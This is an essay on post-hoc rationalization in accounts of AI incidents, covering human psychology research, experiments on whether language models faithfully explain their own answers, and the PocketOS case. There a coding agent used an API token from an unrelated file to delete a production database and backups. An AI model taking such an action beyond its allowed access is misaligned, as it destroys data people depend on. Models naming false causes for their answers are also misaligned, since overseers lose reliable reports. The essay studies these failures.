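# Post-hoc rationalization in accounts of AI incidents, by developers and by models

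## How explanations made after the event go wrong

Post-hoc rationalization means giving reasons for an act that make it look sensible but did not produce it. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied it in people, and it can also occur in accounts of AI incidents. After an AI system does harm, its developer usually publishes a reconstruction of the event, and somebody usually asks the model why it did what it did. Either account can be sincere and plausible but wrong about the cause. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic accepted a model's stated belief as the explanation of a set of incidents, then withdrew that explanation after further tests.

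In an invented example, a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to tidy a shared folder, and the agent deletes a file of customer invoices. When an employee asks why, the model writes that it misread the instruction to clear out old files as covering everything in the folder. In a report two days later, the company blames a permission setting that let the agent delete files it should only have been able to read. Both explanations fit the log, which contains the instruction, the setting and the delete command. The log also shows that a minute before deleting the file, the agent opened an out-of-date note listing it as safe to remove, but neither explanation mentions this.

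### Four questions in one account

An incident account is a statement, made after a harmful event, of what happened and why. This involves at least four questions, which most accounts answer without separating them.

The log can establish which command ran, when, and on which file, because it was recorded during the event. Identifying what caused the deletion requires asking what would have happened under different conditions. The invoices would almost certainly have survived under a tighter permission setting. They might also have survived without the note, but nobody has checked. The deletion can have more than one cause, and the loose setting does not explain why the agent removed the invoices and left other files alone. The model's remark about misreading the instruction is evidence, if it is evidence of anything, of what the agent took its reasons to be, which is a separate question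 from what caused the deletion. Responsibility depends on duties as well as causes, so the company may be answerable for the setting even if the note led the agent to delete the file.

Explanations mislead when readers take an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. When an agent says "I misread the instruction," it gives a reason, but readers take it for the cause. "The permission was too broad" identifies something the company should have done differently, which helps in deciding what to fix but is a poor guide to whether the agent will delete the wrong file next month in a folder where it needs delete permission.

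False accounts also differ in how they arise. A person lies when they say something they believe is untrue in order to mislead, as an employee would if they had widened the permission but blamed the model. An honest error comes from bad evidence, such as a log read in the wrong time zone, and better evidence corrects it. Confabulation is producing a false explanation without intending to deceive or noticing that it is invented.

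The line between confabulation and rationalization is less clear. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, traces confabulation to ignorance: the speaker doesn't have access to the right explanation and supplies another. Rationalization aims at justification, and the speaker may have a less flattering explanation available but reject it. Her example is a person who walks past a beggar in icy rain, sees a friend stop and give money, and then reflects that beggars only spend it on drugs. This person could admit to having kept walking because of the cold and the bother of getting out a wallet, and add that keeping the money happened to be right anyway. Few people are that detached. Most come to believe that the justification was their reason at the time, which makes the rationalization a confabulation as well. Jefferson classes rationalization with motivated reasoning,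 which is interpreting evidence in a way that permits a course already chosen. Motivated reasoning can also come before an act, in which case it is part of the cause.

These distinctions depend on what a speaker knew and intended, which is hard to establish even for people. A model's self-explanation, the reason it gives afterwards for something it did, does not settle what it knew or intended. Researchers therefore often ask a narrower question: whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that changed the behaviour.

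### How people misreport their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the classic evidence that sincere people give unfaithful explanations. In one experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually everyone denied it, often with a worried glance at the interviewer. A companion study with four different nightgowns and 378 people also found a position effect.

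Shoppers may not have wanted to look foolish by citing something as odd as position on a table. That objection is weaker for the word-pair experiment, in which 81 students memorized a list of pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning the relevant pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them when asked why they had given their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports were often wrong. The pairs influenced answers for some words without anyone reporting it, while for other words more than twice as many students reported an influence as had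 actually been influenced.

In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people credited the wrong cause for their own solution to a problem. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to one cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. Some people had seen Maier twirl a weight on a string before he swung the cord, a hint that other trials had shown to be useless. All of them said this hint had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had.

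Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behavior by picking a plausible cause from their theories about what usually causes what, rather than by remembering the process. If so, an outsider with the same theories should give the same explanations. In an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then estimated how much each detail had influenced them. Other women, who saw no file, guessed how such details would influence a person. The two sets of estimates correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99.

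For ratings of intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what ought to count, the readers' reports closely matched the real effects (a correlation of 0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For ratings of liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects. A correct report is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

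The same theory explains why people are often right. A person who dislikes a stranger for having hit them will give the correct reason, since the blow is memorable and an obvious cause. Reports go wrong when the real influence is slight, odd or forgotten and a more plausible explanation is available. They should also become more stereotyped as the delay between the event and the report grows. People know things that observers don't, such as what they were paying attention to and what they intended. Nisbett and Wilson think people mistake this private knowledge for direct observation of the mental process itself.

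The two psychologists chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They grant that the detail they manipulated may often have been one cause among several, so some people who named a different cause may have been right. Critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found signs that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that a sincere and confident report can miss an influence that a comparison of groups clearly shows. The experimenters' own predictions were often wrong too. They learned only by comparing groups that most of the details they expected to matter made no difference, and that many they expected to have no effect did matter.

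Software engineers who investigate outages have run into the same problem with their colleagues. The blog post *Why you can’t just ask “why”* describes programmers in the 1980s who interviewed experts and built programs from the rules the experts said they followed. The programs never matched the experts, who had been inventing rules without knowing it. The post recommends asking engineers what they were doing when the alarm went off, where they looked first, what they saw, and whether they had seen that symptom before, instead of asking them to explain their actions. These questions prompt people to recall what they had in front of them, which is the kind of information human memory is best at supplying.

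### Judging an event when its outcome is known

Another weakness of a developer's reconstruction is that the engineers who write it know the file is gone, and that knowledge changes how they see everything that came before. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original article, describes the founding experiments from 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group got only the passage. Four other groups also got a last sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

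In all 24 comparisons, people who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than people who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For a British victory, the figures were 57.2 per cent with the ending and 33.8 per cent without. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, people who had read no ending rated its relevance at 4.28, compared with 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had.

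Asking people to set their knowledge aside barely helped. Fischhoff told another 80 students the ending and instructed them to answer as if they did not know it, but they still overestimated its likelihood by 9.2 points. When 94 others had to guess what uninformed students had answered, the overestimate was 8.7 points. An engineer who writes that the risk "should have been obvious" may be showing the same bias. The bias also keeps people from learning from what happened. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the past seems free of surprises and the future is full of them.

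Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect in 2021, but two others, from 2024 and 2025, did not. Researchers have documented hindsight bias in fields as different as medical diagnosis and labour disputes, so the failed replications probably do not overturn it. They are, however, a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

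Outcome bias is related to hindsight bias and easily confused with it. Hindsight bias distorts how likely an event seems to have been, whereas outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases to rate from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 per cent of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The average gap across all the matched pairs was 0.70.

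This result came from only twenty students, but it has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating of the decision was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Even the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

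Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are sometimes relevant. When an outsider does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is reasonable first evidence of a bad decision. The error is to count the outcome again once the outsider has that knowledge. Baron and Hershey add that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into decisions that turned out well, and this may matter most for incident accounts. If the company in the example had given the same broad permission to fifty other agents without mishap, there would be no report on those fifty, and the permission would seem to explain the incident far better than it does.

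### In defence of rationalizing

Some philosophers and psychologists think rationalization is judged too harshly. The essay *Rational Rationalization* sets out one defence of it, a theory by the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman. Much human behaviour comes from instinct, habit or social convention rather than reasoning, but it may still be sensible because evolution, past rewards or culture shaped it. A woman who recoils from a snake without knowing that snakes can be venomous may explain her reaction by deciding that they are dangerous. That belief did not make her recoil, but it is true and she can use it to plan her next walk. Cushman thinks that when people ask themselves why they did something, they really work out what facts would have made it worth doing.

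The argument holds only if the behaviour had some hidden wisdom in it and the invented reason is a sensible guess. The first is a poor assumption about an incident, because the act under examination did harm. The second can also fail, since the woman might have concluded that snakes breathe fire. Even where the argument holds, it shows only that an invented reason can improve later decisions, not that the reason correctly explains the past.

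Jefferson reports a milder defence from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who treats everyday confabulations as attempts to avoid admitting ignorance, which is more innocent than avoiding a truth one could have faced. Jesse Summers goes further and finds a moral benefit. Someone who gives a beggar money out of fear, but sincerely attributes it to kindness, then feels some pressure to be kind to the next beggar to stay consistent. Jefferson accepts this but points out that the same pressure can just as easily lead to worse behaviour. Someone who decides that beggars waste the money now has a principle for never giving. People can also gradually fit their standards to their behaviour, like a consultant who overbills by a trivial amount, finds it acceptable, and moves on to larger sums. The effects depend on how good the adopted principle is, and hardly at all on whether the explanation was true.

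An organization that explains an accident faces the same pressure. If the company in the example tells its customers that the permission setting caused the accident, its engineers will tighten permissions, which is useful whatever the cause was. But they will also have a lasting reason not to investigate what the agent read before it acted.

### What happens when someone asks a model why

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for each token, layer by layer. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In an agent, the model writes a reasoning trace (text for itself before and between its actions) and commands. The surrounding program carries out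 the commands, as it did with the invoices.

Then the employee types the question. The program adds it to the transcript and gives the model the whole transcript again, or what remains of it. Some systems drop earlier reasoning traces. In a long session, the program may also have used compaction, which replaces the early part of the transcript with a summary so that the agent can keep working, and the out-of-date note may have been lost. The model then writes a likely continuation, as always. After a question about a wrongly deleted file, a likely continuation is an apology with a reason in it. The wording of the question also affects the answer. If the employee asks why the agent ignored its instructions, the answer has to fit the claim that it ignored them.

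In most current models, some of the earlier computation is still available when the model writes its explanation. The activations for a token depend only on the text up to that token, so reading the same transcript again produces the same activations, apart from rounding, and the software often caches them. The model may therefore have access to some trace of what drove the deletion. That access is incomplete, because the software carries over only the token it picked at each step, not the final probabilities it picked from. The explanation also may not use the information that is available. Training largely rewards answers that people find helpful and convincing, and trainers seldom have a record of the true internal cause to check an explanation against. If the company has since switched to a newer model, the explanation comes from a different model than the one that carried out the deletion.

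In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) concludes that a model's statements about its own output are not explanations. He argues that a real explanation must be grounded in the mechanism that produced the output, namely the training data, the model's parameters and the activations. Interpretability methods, which measure what a model represents or computes internally, are meant to provide such explanations. When a model answers a question about its output, it generates more text by the same process, and the new text is no more authoritative than the old. This is still true when a single request asks for both answer and explanation, even if that makes the answer more coherent. Sarkar thinks that even the term "post-hoc rationalization" credits the model with too much reflection, and he proposes "exoplanation" for a statement that stands outside what it is supposed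 to explain. He still thinks readers can use such statements as arguments to weigh for and against an answer, provided the interface warns them that the statements are not explanations.

His argument rules out self-explanation only if information about the process is unavailable when the model writes its explanation. Some earlier activations are available, so the way the software runs does not make self-explanation impossible, and the question has to be tested by experiments on what models report. Many causes of an agent's behaviour are also in the transcript, in an instruction, an error message or a file the agent opened. A model that rereads the transcript can name the right cause without any access to its own workings, much as the women in the job-applicant study were right about intelligence.

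Suppose the model, asked a second time, mentions the out-of-date note. That explanation may well be correct, but anyone reading the same log could have guessed it, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard it is not evidence of self-knowledge. It is still worth testing. The company can remove the note from the folder, rerun the agent many times from just before it opened the note, and count how often it leaves the invoices intact. Researchers call this resampling. It is the same kind of comparison that showed the shoppers' explanations were wrong.

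## Experiments on models explaining what they have already done

After a real accident nobody knows the cause for certain, so there is nothing to check the model's explanation against. Researchers get round this by planting a cause. They add to a question something that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that somebody favours option B, and ask the model the question with and without it. If the model picks B far more often with the remark, the remark is a cause of those answers. The researchers then ask the model why it chose B and count how often it mentions the remark. Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment worked the same way, with "ocean-moon" as the planted cause. The model is explaining an answer it has already given, so this differs from testing whether the reasoning trace it wrote beforehand was faithful.

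### A cause that models seldom name

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran the test on four small language models, using 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One added sentence said that a domain expert had reviewed the question and concluded that a particular option, always a wrong one, was correct. The sentence gives an opinion, not an instruction, so a model that goes along with it is not simply doing as it was told.

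Without the sentence giving the expert's opinion, three of the four models chose the wrong option in question about 22 per cent of the time. With it, the rate rose by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B. It rose by about 30 points in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. The expert's opinion almost certainly caused most of these answers.

Eftekharizadeh then gave each model the same question, with the expert's opinion still in it, followed by the wrong answer and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of items. Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4 per cent, but mainly on questions where it had not followed the expert. It mentioned the opinion on 16.7 per cent of those questions, compared with 3.1 per cent of the questions where it had followed the expert.

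Some details of the method could have lowered these rates. Each explanation stopped after 48 tokens, and a model might have mentioned the expert later. The keyword search could also have missed mentions, although Eftekharizadeh checked all 8,464 explanations with wider searches and found only eight that the first search had missed, seven of them cut off just before the keyword. The prompt also assigned the wrong answer to the model even when it had chosen something else, so in some explanations the model defends a choice it never made. But the rates are just as low on the questions where the model had followed the expert (1.8 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.5 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B). A more important limit is that these models are far smaller than those that companies use as agents.

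The prompt may contribute by presenting the answer as the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a 2025 study, found that a model was less likely to change its answer when it could see the earlier one. The effect disappeared when researchers told the model that the earlier answer came from a different model. It then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time with the earlier one visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden. The experiment tested second answers rather than explanations, but a question that begins "why did you choose" puts a model in much the same position.

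### What silence leaves open

The mention rates can't show that the models were unaware of what influenced their answers, because two different processes would produce the same transcript. The computation that writes the explanation might never use the expert's opinion, and the model might build a case for option X from what it knows about the subject. Or the computation might use the opinion without naming it. The opinion could, for instance, lead the model to pick different arguments or state them more firmly.

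The difference affects what to try next, even though the explanation omits the cause either way. If the model is using the information while it writes, better questions or better training might bring it out, but if the information plays no part, asking again will only produce another guess.

### Three attempts to look inside

Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the models' internal activity in three ways as they explained themselves. Each measurement appeared to show that the explanation depended on the expert's opinion. For each, Eftekharizadeh also ran a control version that removed the identity of the favoured option, and checked how much of the effect remained.

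One method was to disable or replace the model's components one at a time to see which mattered. In earlier work with a different cue, this method had identified 24 of 476 components that accounted for 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer, nearly three times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kind. But for the explanation, the signal was too weak to pass the reliability test that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. Some components affect almost any text a model writes, so finding that a few of them matter does not show that they carry the expert's opinion.

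Eftekharizadeh also copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. This changed the prediction of the explanation's next word by 0.194 on the scale used. Copying activations from a run where the expert had favoured a different option changed it by 0.189. Because the change was nearly the same whichever opinion the activations came from, it does not show whether the explanation used the opinion.

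The most ambitious method looked for the expert's opinion in the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions, which are weighted combinations of a token's activations, to track which option the expert had named. On questions left out of the fitting, these directions accounted for between 94 and 97 per cent of the variation that came from switching the named option, so the activations clearly contained the information. To test whether the explanation used it, Eftekharizadeh erased the part of the activations that lay along the direction and measured how the probabilities for the next word shifted. The benchmark was the shift caused by changing the sentence so that the expert favoured another wrong option.

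The erasure had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B and a negligible one in Qwen3-8B. Its largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.28 per cent of the shift from changing the sentence. This effect was tiny but reliably above zero, and in all three repetitions it exceeded the effect of erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties. Many researchers would have run no further tests and reported that the explanation draws on the expert's opinion.

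The scrambled-label control shows why that would have been a mistake. Eftekharizadeh fitted a new direction with the same activations and procedure, but first shuffled the labels for which option the expert had named, separately for each question. This direction should carry no information about the expert's choice, yet erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, when the rule fixed beforehand allowed less than half. The two erasures were of similar size, so a bigger edit doesn't explain the result. Most of the apparent dependence on the opinion came from the fitting procedure. The control is imperfect because shuffling also changed which pairs of options occurred together, but the random direction alone would not have revealed the problem.

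Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested last, did pass on one measure. In this test, the intervention replaced the part of the activations along the direction with what it would have been if the expert had named another option. The effect was 0.047 per cent of the shift from changing the sentence, clearly larger than the effect of either control. However, the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the edit along the random one, and a larger edit may well have a larger effect whatever it contains. In all these tests, moreover, the expert's choice changed while the answer under discussion stayed the same, so the expert went from agreeing with the answer to contradicting it. The model may therefore have responded to the disagreement rather than to the option named.

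Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access is "not established". The explanation could still depend on the opinion through some part of the computation that these edits did not change. But the experiments do rule out the common shortcut of finding a cause represented inside a model while it explains itself and concluding that the explanation used it.

### Confessions and reports that follow the conversation

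After an accident, people usually question a model that has just learned, if only from the question, that it did something wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) records what models write in that position. Six models had to match three handwritten exam answers to a question about happiness with the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal and guarded answer, and the oldest had written about ice hockey tickets. Lee then told the models who had written each answer and asked what had led to their original choices, in 603 sessions altogether.

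DeepSeek V4 did worst when it saw the answers without any background. It matched 23 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 33, and stated an average confidence of 88 per cent. In 38 of 42 sessions it attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult. It also wrote the most self-critical explanations. Of its 114 explanations, 108 opened by thanking the user, and 68 contained some form of the word "stereotype", in one case writing that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. Claude Fable 5, which got 94 per cent right, used the word in 18 of its 96 explanations.

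How contrite a model's explanations sound seems to depend largely on its habits of expression, and less on how many mistakes it makes. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4 but used the word in only 2 of 114 explanations.

Lee takes the results to mean that such explanations are plausible text, not a readout of the process behind the judgment. The evidence may not support so strong a conclusion, because DeepSeek V4's confession may well be correct. Its errors fit the stereotype that formal writers are older, and Lee describes it as the model most governed by the bias it names. But anyone who had seen the three texts, the wrong guesses and the real ages could have made the same diagnosis. Models that can name the bias afterwards also don't seem to be better at avoiding it. In some sessions Lee warned the models beforehand that writers adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol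 improved from 63 to 84 per cent, but DeepSeek V4 did not improve.

The study covered only three short texts, and its main measure counted every use of a word, whether or not it expressed self-blame. Each session was separate, so the study cannot show whether a confession would improve a model's later answers in the same conversation. It still gives a reason not to be impressed when a model responds to an accident with a frank and detailed apology.

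In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether a model's reports about itself change when only the wording around a task changes. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, they also had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One of their tools was described as clearing accumulated strain and restoring the model to a neutral state, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete.

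After using the tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was still just as hopeless. A tool that only reported the system's status had little or no effect on three models and a smaller effect, 0.57 points, on Grok 4. Most of the drop came from the first tool's description, since ratings fell just as far when Szeider kept the description but made the returned message neutral. Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Ratings still fell in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

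Szeider allows for two explanations. The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief, or the description may have changed something in their processing, which they then reported accurately, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. In either case, the rating is a poor guide to how the task is going. The models were reporting a state during the work, not explaining a past act, so the results bear on self-explanation only indirectly. They are still relevant because a few words in the transcript can change what a model reports about itself when nothing else has changed.

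### Evidence that explanations are informative

The evidence so far is mostly discouraging, but it comes largely from situations designed to mislead models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that planted cues provide less and less evidence, because stronger models fall for them less often. They propose testing whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do in similar cases, as it should if it reports how the model really decides.

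In one task used by Mayne and colleagues, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. A second model, the predictor, sees both patients and the first model's original answer, and guesses how that model will answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers ran such tests on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, covering medicine, income, staff turnover, marketing and moral dilemmas, with five predictors.

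Predictors often guess right without any help, so a raw gain in accuracy would undersell the explanations. The researchers divide the gain by the room there was for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it. They have gained 9 points out of a possible 30, a normalized gain of 30 per cent. Perfect prediction would give 100 per cent, and an explanation that made predictions worse would give a negative number. The actual scores for the 18 models ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. With the best explanations, predictors avoided about a third of the mistakes they would otherwise have made.

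A sensible explanation of heart disease might help a predictor no matter who wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This test is close to the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for people, and the models met it. In all five families tested, the models' own explanations helped more than the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which writes no reasoning trace, so it can't come from a private record of the model's reasoning.

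This is the best evidence in the section that self-explanations contain information an observer could not have supplied, but the amount is small. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations, and the gap was smaller in the other families. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could work out from the question and the answer. The researchers also varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so the results don't come only from explanations given after the answer.

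Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. Of all the datasets, moral dilemmas had the lowest normalized gain, 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes.

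### Predicting a tendency and explaining one act

A prediction test gives an investigator some information about what produced a single act. If a model's explanation for a diagnosis is that the patient's age decided it, and changing only the age reverses the diagnosis, then the explanation has identified something that made a difference in that case. Testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behavior is closely related to finding the cause of one act when that cause is one of the features the researchers vary.

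An explanation can help predict a model's other decisions but omit what caused the one it is meant to explain. For example, if the heart disease prompt also contained a remark from a supposed expert, that remark could decide the diagnosis, yet the model might cite only the weight it usually gives to age and chest pain. This explanation might predict its other diagnoses quite well, and the test would not catch the omission, because the cases it compares differ only in the patients' details. An explanation can also be correct but useless for prediction. In the invoice example, "I deleted the file because a note listed it as safe to remove" might be exactly right but not help predict what the agent does in a folder without such a note.

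This problem is worse for incidents, because people investigate them when an agent has done something unusual. An accurate description of how the agent normally tidies folders would predict all the times it left the invoices alone, but not the incident. A normalized gain is also an average over thousands of cases, and someone reading a single explanation cannot tell from the text whether it is helpful or one of the misleading minority.

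Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests like these, which change the input and observe the answer, are an unreliable way to measure faithfulness in language models. The same model may answer the same question differently on another run, removing a comma can change its answer, and it may rely on what it learned in training and ignore the altered text. These problems are real, but they affect some experiments more than others. Chance variation is very unlikely to push thousands of answers towards the particular option an expert has named. Mayne and colleagues also estimated the effect of randomness for two of their models. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8 per cent for one and 91.0 per cent for the other, while the explanations achieved about 35 per cent for both, so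 inconsistent answers do not account for most of the shortfall. The objection is stronger when a researcher treats a single changed answer as proof that a word mattered.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions, for instance by supplying arguments to weigh. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers still need to find out whether explanations are faithful.

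### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If models have some usable information about their own decisions, training might teach them to report more of it. But nobody can write out the correct explanations beforehand, because a factor that changed one model's answer may have made no difference to another's. The training material therefore has to come from the behaviour of the model being trained.

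Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a simple method to make training examples of faithful explanations. They gave a model a short text to classify, such as "I hate waking up early", and blanked out each word in turn. They treated the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer as the explanation the model should have given. They trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 of these examples. They then tested each trained model by removing the word it named and checking whether its answer changed.

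When the models judged the sentiment of short posts, the share of explanations that passed rose from 12 to 30 per cent in the smaller model and from 14 to 26 per cent in the larger. Scores are low partly because removing a single word often leaves an answer unchanged, however important the word is. The constructed explanations used for training passed only 34 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger, so both models came fairly close to the standard they were trained on. The researchers also had models blank out the important word themselves, or rewrite the sentence to flip the answer. Across the three formats, three tasks and two models, scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations.

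The training carried over much less to new tasks. After learning to name important words in posts, the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points at explaining how it judged whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points at explaining how it sorted news headlines by topic. For the other two formats, Doi and colleagues found no reliable improvement on unfamiliar tasks. Skills did transfer between formats within a task. A model that had learned to name the important word also got better at rewriting the sentence, which suggests the training taught more than a fixed form of words.

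Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, returned to planted causes and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. A model therefore could not do well by mentioning every insertion or by mentioning none. They scored the models by the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

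| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before training | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before training | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The gains on familiar tasks are large, and those for opinions are the most encouraging result here, since models normally fail to mention opinions of this sort. Results on new tasks vary widely. Qwen3-8B kept its whole improvement for opinions and Llama-3.1-8B kept about a third, while for random words both ended close to zero. Training on one kind of insertion did little for the other. Cheah and colleagues highlight one exception, a score of 0.178 for Llama-3.1-8B. Their text describes it as a transfer from random words to opinions,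 but their results table lists it as a transfer from opinions to random words.

The random-word results are also open to the objection about oversensitive models. In one example, the researchers inserted "tutorially" into a question about someone giving directions, and the answer changed. A different meaningless word in the same place might have changed it too. An explanation that mentions "tutorially" would earn the reward, but it arguably wouldn't explain why the model answered as it did.

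Training creates a further problem, because it can change the behaviour that the explanations are supposed to describe. Cheah and colleagues used the original model to label which insertions were influential and did not update these labels during training. They acknowledge that part of the gain may have come from the model's answers moving towards the old labels. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains a model on explanations of its original behaviour, then tests whether its new explanations better fit the original model or the trained one. The paper reports that the new explanations follow the changed behaviour, even though the training examples stay the same. If this result holds more widely, this kind of training does more than teach a model to repeat facts about the original model.

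For accidents, the most important question is whether training a model to admit one kind of influence also makes it admit others. Trainers can reward a model for admitting that a teacher's opinion swayed it because they planted the opinion. An accident can have a cause that no one planted, such as an out-of-date note in an invoice folder, and an agent trained to mention opinions may be no better at mentioning notes.

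## What companies and models said after accidents in use

When an AI agent does damage in real use, no experimenter has planted the cause, so investigators can only check an explanation against records and other people's explanations. The records usually show what the system did but often not why, and people tend to fill that gap with the model's own explanation.

### PocketOS: a confession and what supports it

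On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and vehicles. The database held the live data that customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

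According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It looked for an API token, a code that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old, and he spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

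Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked this or read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented the reply as evidence of how agents fail, not speculation, because it was "the agent on the record, in writing".

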